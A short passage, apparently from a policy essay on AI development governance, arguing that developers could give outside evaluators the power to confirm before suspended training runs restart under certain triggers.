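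An evaluator with access but no role in the plan can only describe a problem. Under the specific trigger in the earlier table, suspended runs cannot restart without the outside evaluator's confirmation. A developer that wants others to trust its estimates could grant an evaluator that power for a few triggers now, while it is still easy to honour.
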